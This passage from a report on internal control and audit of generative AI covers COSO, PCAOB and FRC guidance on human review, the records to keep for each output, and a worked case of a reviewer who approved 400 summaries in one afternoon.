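COSO, a joint body of five accounting and finance associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. In February 2026 it applied the framework to generative AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*. The guidance treats AI outputs as "claims requiring validation" and recommends human review in proportion to the risk, ranging from repeating all of the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions. Other options include testing the tool on known cases, comparing several models and monitoring outputs for unusual patterns. COSO also recommends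 that people who can change an AI system's settings should not approve its outputs.

For financial reporting, COSO distinguishes between relying on AI and using its help. Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. A manager who approves the entries after seeing only the AI's output is relying on it. The company then needs to document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, record how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control works. If an employee instead repeats the matching and documents the result, COSO does not count this as reliance, and the company may need less evidence about the AI.

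The distinction between reliance and non-reliance is useful, but COSO applies it too generously by counting a firm that repeats only a sample of the matches as not relying on the AI. If an employee repeats 50 of 1,000 matches, the firm still depends on the AI for the other 950. Even if all 50 are correct, up to about 6% of the matches could be wrong, at 95% confidence. A firm that samples should therefore keep the same evidence about the tool as a firm that openly relies on it.

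One of COSO's examples shows how a review can catch an omission. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI failed to record a monthly expense. The team noticed the omission at the end of the month, when it investigated why the figures differed from what it expected. Checking the entries the AI had made would not have revealed the missing one.

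COSO also suggests measures for monitoring AI. One is the share of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, which reaches 100% if reviewers approve everything unread. Another, the share of summaries that needed correction, is more useful if the firm knows the tool's error rate. If tests show that 8% of summaries are wrong but reviewers correct only 1%, they are missing at least seven out of every eight errors.

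### When auditors use AI themselves

Audit firms now have to review AI output in their own work. In 2024, PCAOB staff asked several firms, mostly large ones, how they were using generative AI, and reported the answers in *Staff Update on Outreach Activities*. The firms used it mainly for administration and research. Some said that an employee who uses a tool remains responsible for the work, and that supervisors should review it as diligently as work done without AI.

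These were the firms' own policies, not PCAOB requirements, and the same diligence may not be enough. A supervisor can ask a junior auditor how they arrived at a figure, and knows which mistakes juniors tend to make. Neither helps much with a language model. Companies that prepare financial statements told PCAOB staff that inconsistent outputs also raise doubts about whether anyone can audit them.

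The audit software company Fieldguide reported in 2026 that the PCAOB had issued no AI-specific standard or staff guidance and that its AI project was still at the research stage. Audit firms have asked for regular guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*.

In *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, examined how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, based on information it collected in 2024. All six firms tested tools before releasing them, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. When firms monitored a tool at all, they mostly counted how many teams used it, typically for licensing. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations in their approval documents.

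Most of these tools were not generative. The firms used generative AI only for things like chatbots at the time, and their practices may have changed since. But these firms test other companies' controls professionally, so a medicines firm should not assume that its own review will be measured unless it assigns someone to do it.

The FRC then published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which describes a trade-off between testing and review much like the one in draft Annex 22. If a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If staff write their own prompts, central tests are less informative about the outputs, and more extensive review may be appropriate. The guidance gives two examples, both about a hypothetical audit firm, that show how much the balance between testing and review can vary.

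In one example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes to help auditors identify risks. The auditors must still read the minutes themselves, and must look more closely at the cited passages when the summary conflicts with what they know about the company or affects their view of the risks. The firm considered whether a more complex tool might let auditors skip the minutes, but doubted that current models were consistent enough. Requiring a full reading limits the time the tool can save. The tool mainly helps by directing the auditors' attention, and it may flag something they missed.

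In the other example, a tool scores contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly, and auditors examine those above a set score. Nobody routinely checks each contract's score, so a contract that wrongly scores low may get no attention, much like an earlier deviation report missing from a summary. The hypothetical firm relies mainly on testing the tool extensively and setting a suitable threshold, and asks auditors to watch for signs that the scores are wrong.

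A firm that cannot test its tool properly could follow the board minutes example but not the contracts example. In both examples, the auditors remain answerable for the result. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), confirms that using AI does not change regulatory accountability.

### What to keep for each output

An auditor can repeat a review only if the firm saved what the reviewer saw. For the deviation tool, a full record would contain ten items.

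| Item | What an auditor can use it for |
|---|---|
| Input: the investigator's question and any attached files | To check whether the request fell within the tool's approved use |
| Instructions: the standing prompt and settings | To find out whether someone had changed the tool's task |
| Sources: the retrieved passages and the versions of the reports searched | To repeat the review, and to tell a failed search from a bad summary |
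| Model version | To decide which test results apply |
| Raw output: the draft before any edits | To find the errors that the reviewer had a chance to catch |
| Discarded outputs | To see whether someone regenerated the summary until it suited them |
| Edits: every change between the draft and the approved text | To count the errors that the reviewer corrected or introduced |
| Reviewer: a personal account, not a shared one | To check that the person was qualified and independent on that date |
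| Time: when the reviewer opened the draft and sources, and when they decided | To judge whether they had time to check, and whether approval came before use |
| Reason: why the reviewer accepted, rejected or regenerated the output | To judge whether the decision made sense on what the reviewer knew |

A medicines firm could store the standing instructions and test results once, under a version number, and put that number in each deviation file instead of copying everything into it. Similarly, the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) requires audit firms to keep some documentation of an AI tool on each audit file but lets them keep other material centrally. COSO describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork" and says the amount of documentation should match the importance of the use.

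The reviewer's stated reason is the item in the record most likely to become meaningless. An auditor learns nothing if every entry reads "reviewed, no issues", but can check an entry such as "own search found two reports, both cited", which takes a few seconds longer to write.

Some tools can also save the model's reasoning. The FRC suggests including a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes, to help people interpret an output. The chain of thought is another claim for the auditor to check, like any explanation that a model generates.

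The log is a system-generated report, so the auditor must also test whether it is complete and accurate. If the deviation files contain 3,000 approved summaries but the log lists only 2,930 approvals, 70 summaries reached the files without a logged approval. Reviewers should not be able to alter or delete entries. The auditor should compare a few entries with what the software sent, because logs can be wrong about this, as Khatchadourian found with the temperature setting.

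### Four hundred approvals in one afternoon

Suppose an auditor sorts the year's 3,000 approvals by time and finds that one reviewer approved 400 summaries in an afternoon, shortly before an inspection. The reviewer approved one about every 20 seconds and rejected none. A random sample of 25 approvals would probably have included about three from that afternoon, but each would have had a valid signature and looked normal on its own.

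At 20 seconds each, 400 approvals take about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If a proper review takes 25 minutes, they should have taken about 167 hours. Just reading a 300-word summary, without opening any sources, takes about 75 seconds at an ordinary pace.

The lack of rejections is also suspicious. If 8% of the tool's drafts are wrong, the batch should contain about 32 wrong summaries. Even at an error rate of 2%, the chance that all 400 are right is only about 0.03%. The obvious explanation is that the reviewer clicked "approve" without checking, but the auditor should consider several others:

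- The reviewer read the summaries during the previous weeks and entered all the approvals together. The log would then show when they clicked, but not when they read.
- Someone had already moved the doubtful summaries to another queue, so this batch contained only the good ones.
- The reviewer corrected errors in the text instead of rejecting the summaries.
- The outputs were very short, such as "no similar events" for deviations that someone had already searched by hand.
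- A script or another person used the reviewer's account. Intervals of exactly 20 seconds would point to software, because people's timing varies.

Asking the reviewer is a sensible start, but an honest reviewer and a dishonest one might both say that they had read everything earlier. Watching the reviewer next week would show only how they work with an auditor in the room. Inspecting the records can quickly rule out some explanations. For example, the edits would show whether the reviewer had corrected any drafts, and the access log would show whether they had opened the source reports in the preceding weeks, though not whether they had compared them with the summaries.

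Reperformance is the test most likely to settle whether the review worked that afternoon. The auditor picks 60 of the 400 summaries at random and has an independent expert repeat the full review, using the saved drafts and sources. If 8% of drafts are wrong, the expert should find about five wrong drafts. Suppose the expert finds five, and the reviewer approved all of them unchanged. If misses are independent, a reviewer who normally catches 78% of errors would miss all five only about once in 2,000 times (0.22⁵), and one who catches 60% would do so about once in 100. The auditor can conclude that the review did not work that afternoon, even without knowing what the reviewer was doing.

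If the expert finds no wrong drafts, the auditor can't conclude that the reviewer checked the summaries. They may have been unusually easy, or someone may have removed the bad ones beforehand. The auditor then has to rely on the access log and the reviewer's notes. If those are missing, the firm has no evidence that its control operated, even if the summaries appear correct.

After a failed test, the firm has to review all 400 summaries again and search the log for similar sessions. It also needs to find out why the review failed. A reviewer who had 400 summaries to clear before an inspection may have had no realistic way to check them, and retraining that person would not prevent the next backlog. The firm may argue that a later control, such as a second investigator's search, would have caught the errors. PCAOB staff stress that auditors should test a compensating control like this before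 giving the company credit for it.

Approval times are more useful for choosing which reviews to repeat than for enforcing a minimum review time. If the firm made the software refuse any approval that took less than ten minutes, reviewers could leave the summary open while they did something else, and the log would no longer show the pattern that alerted the auditor.
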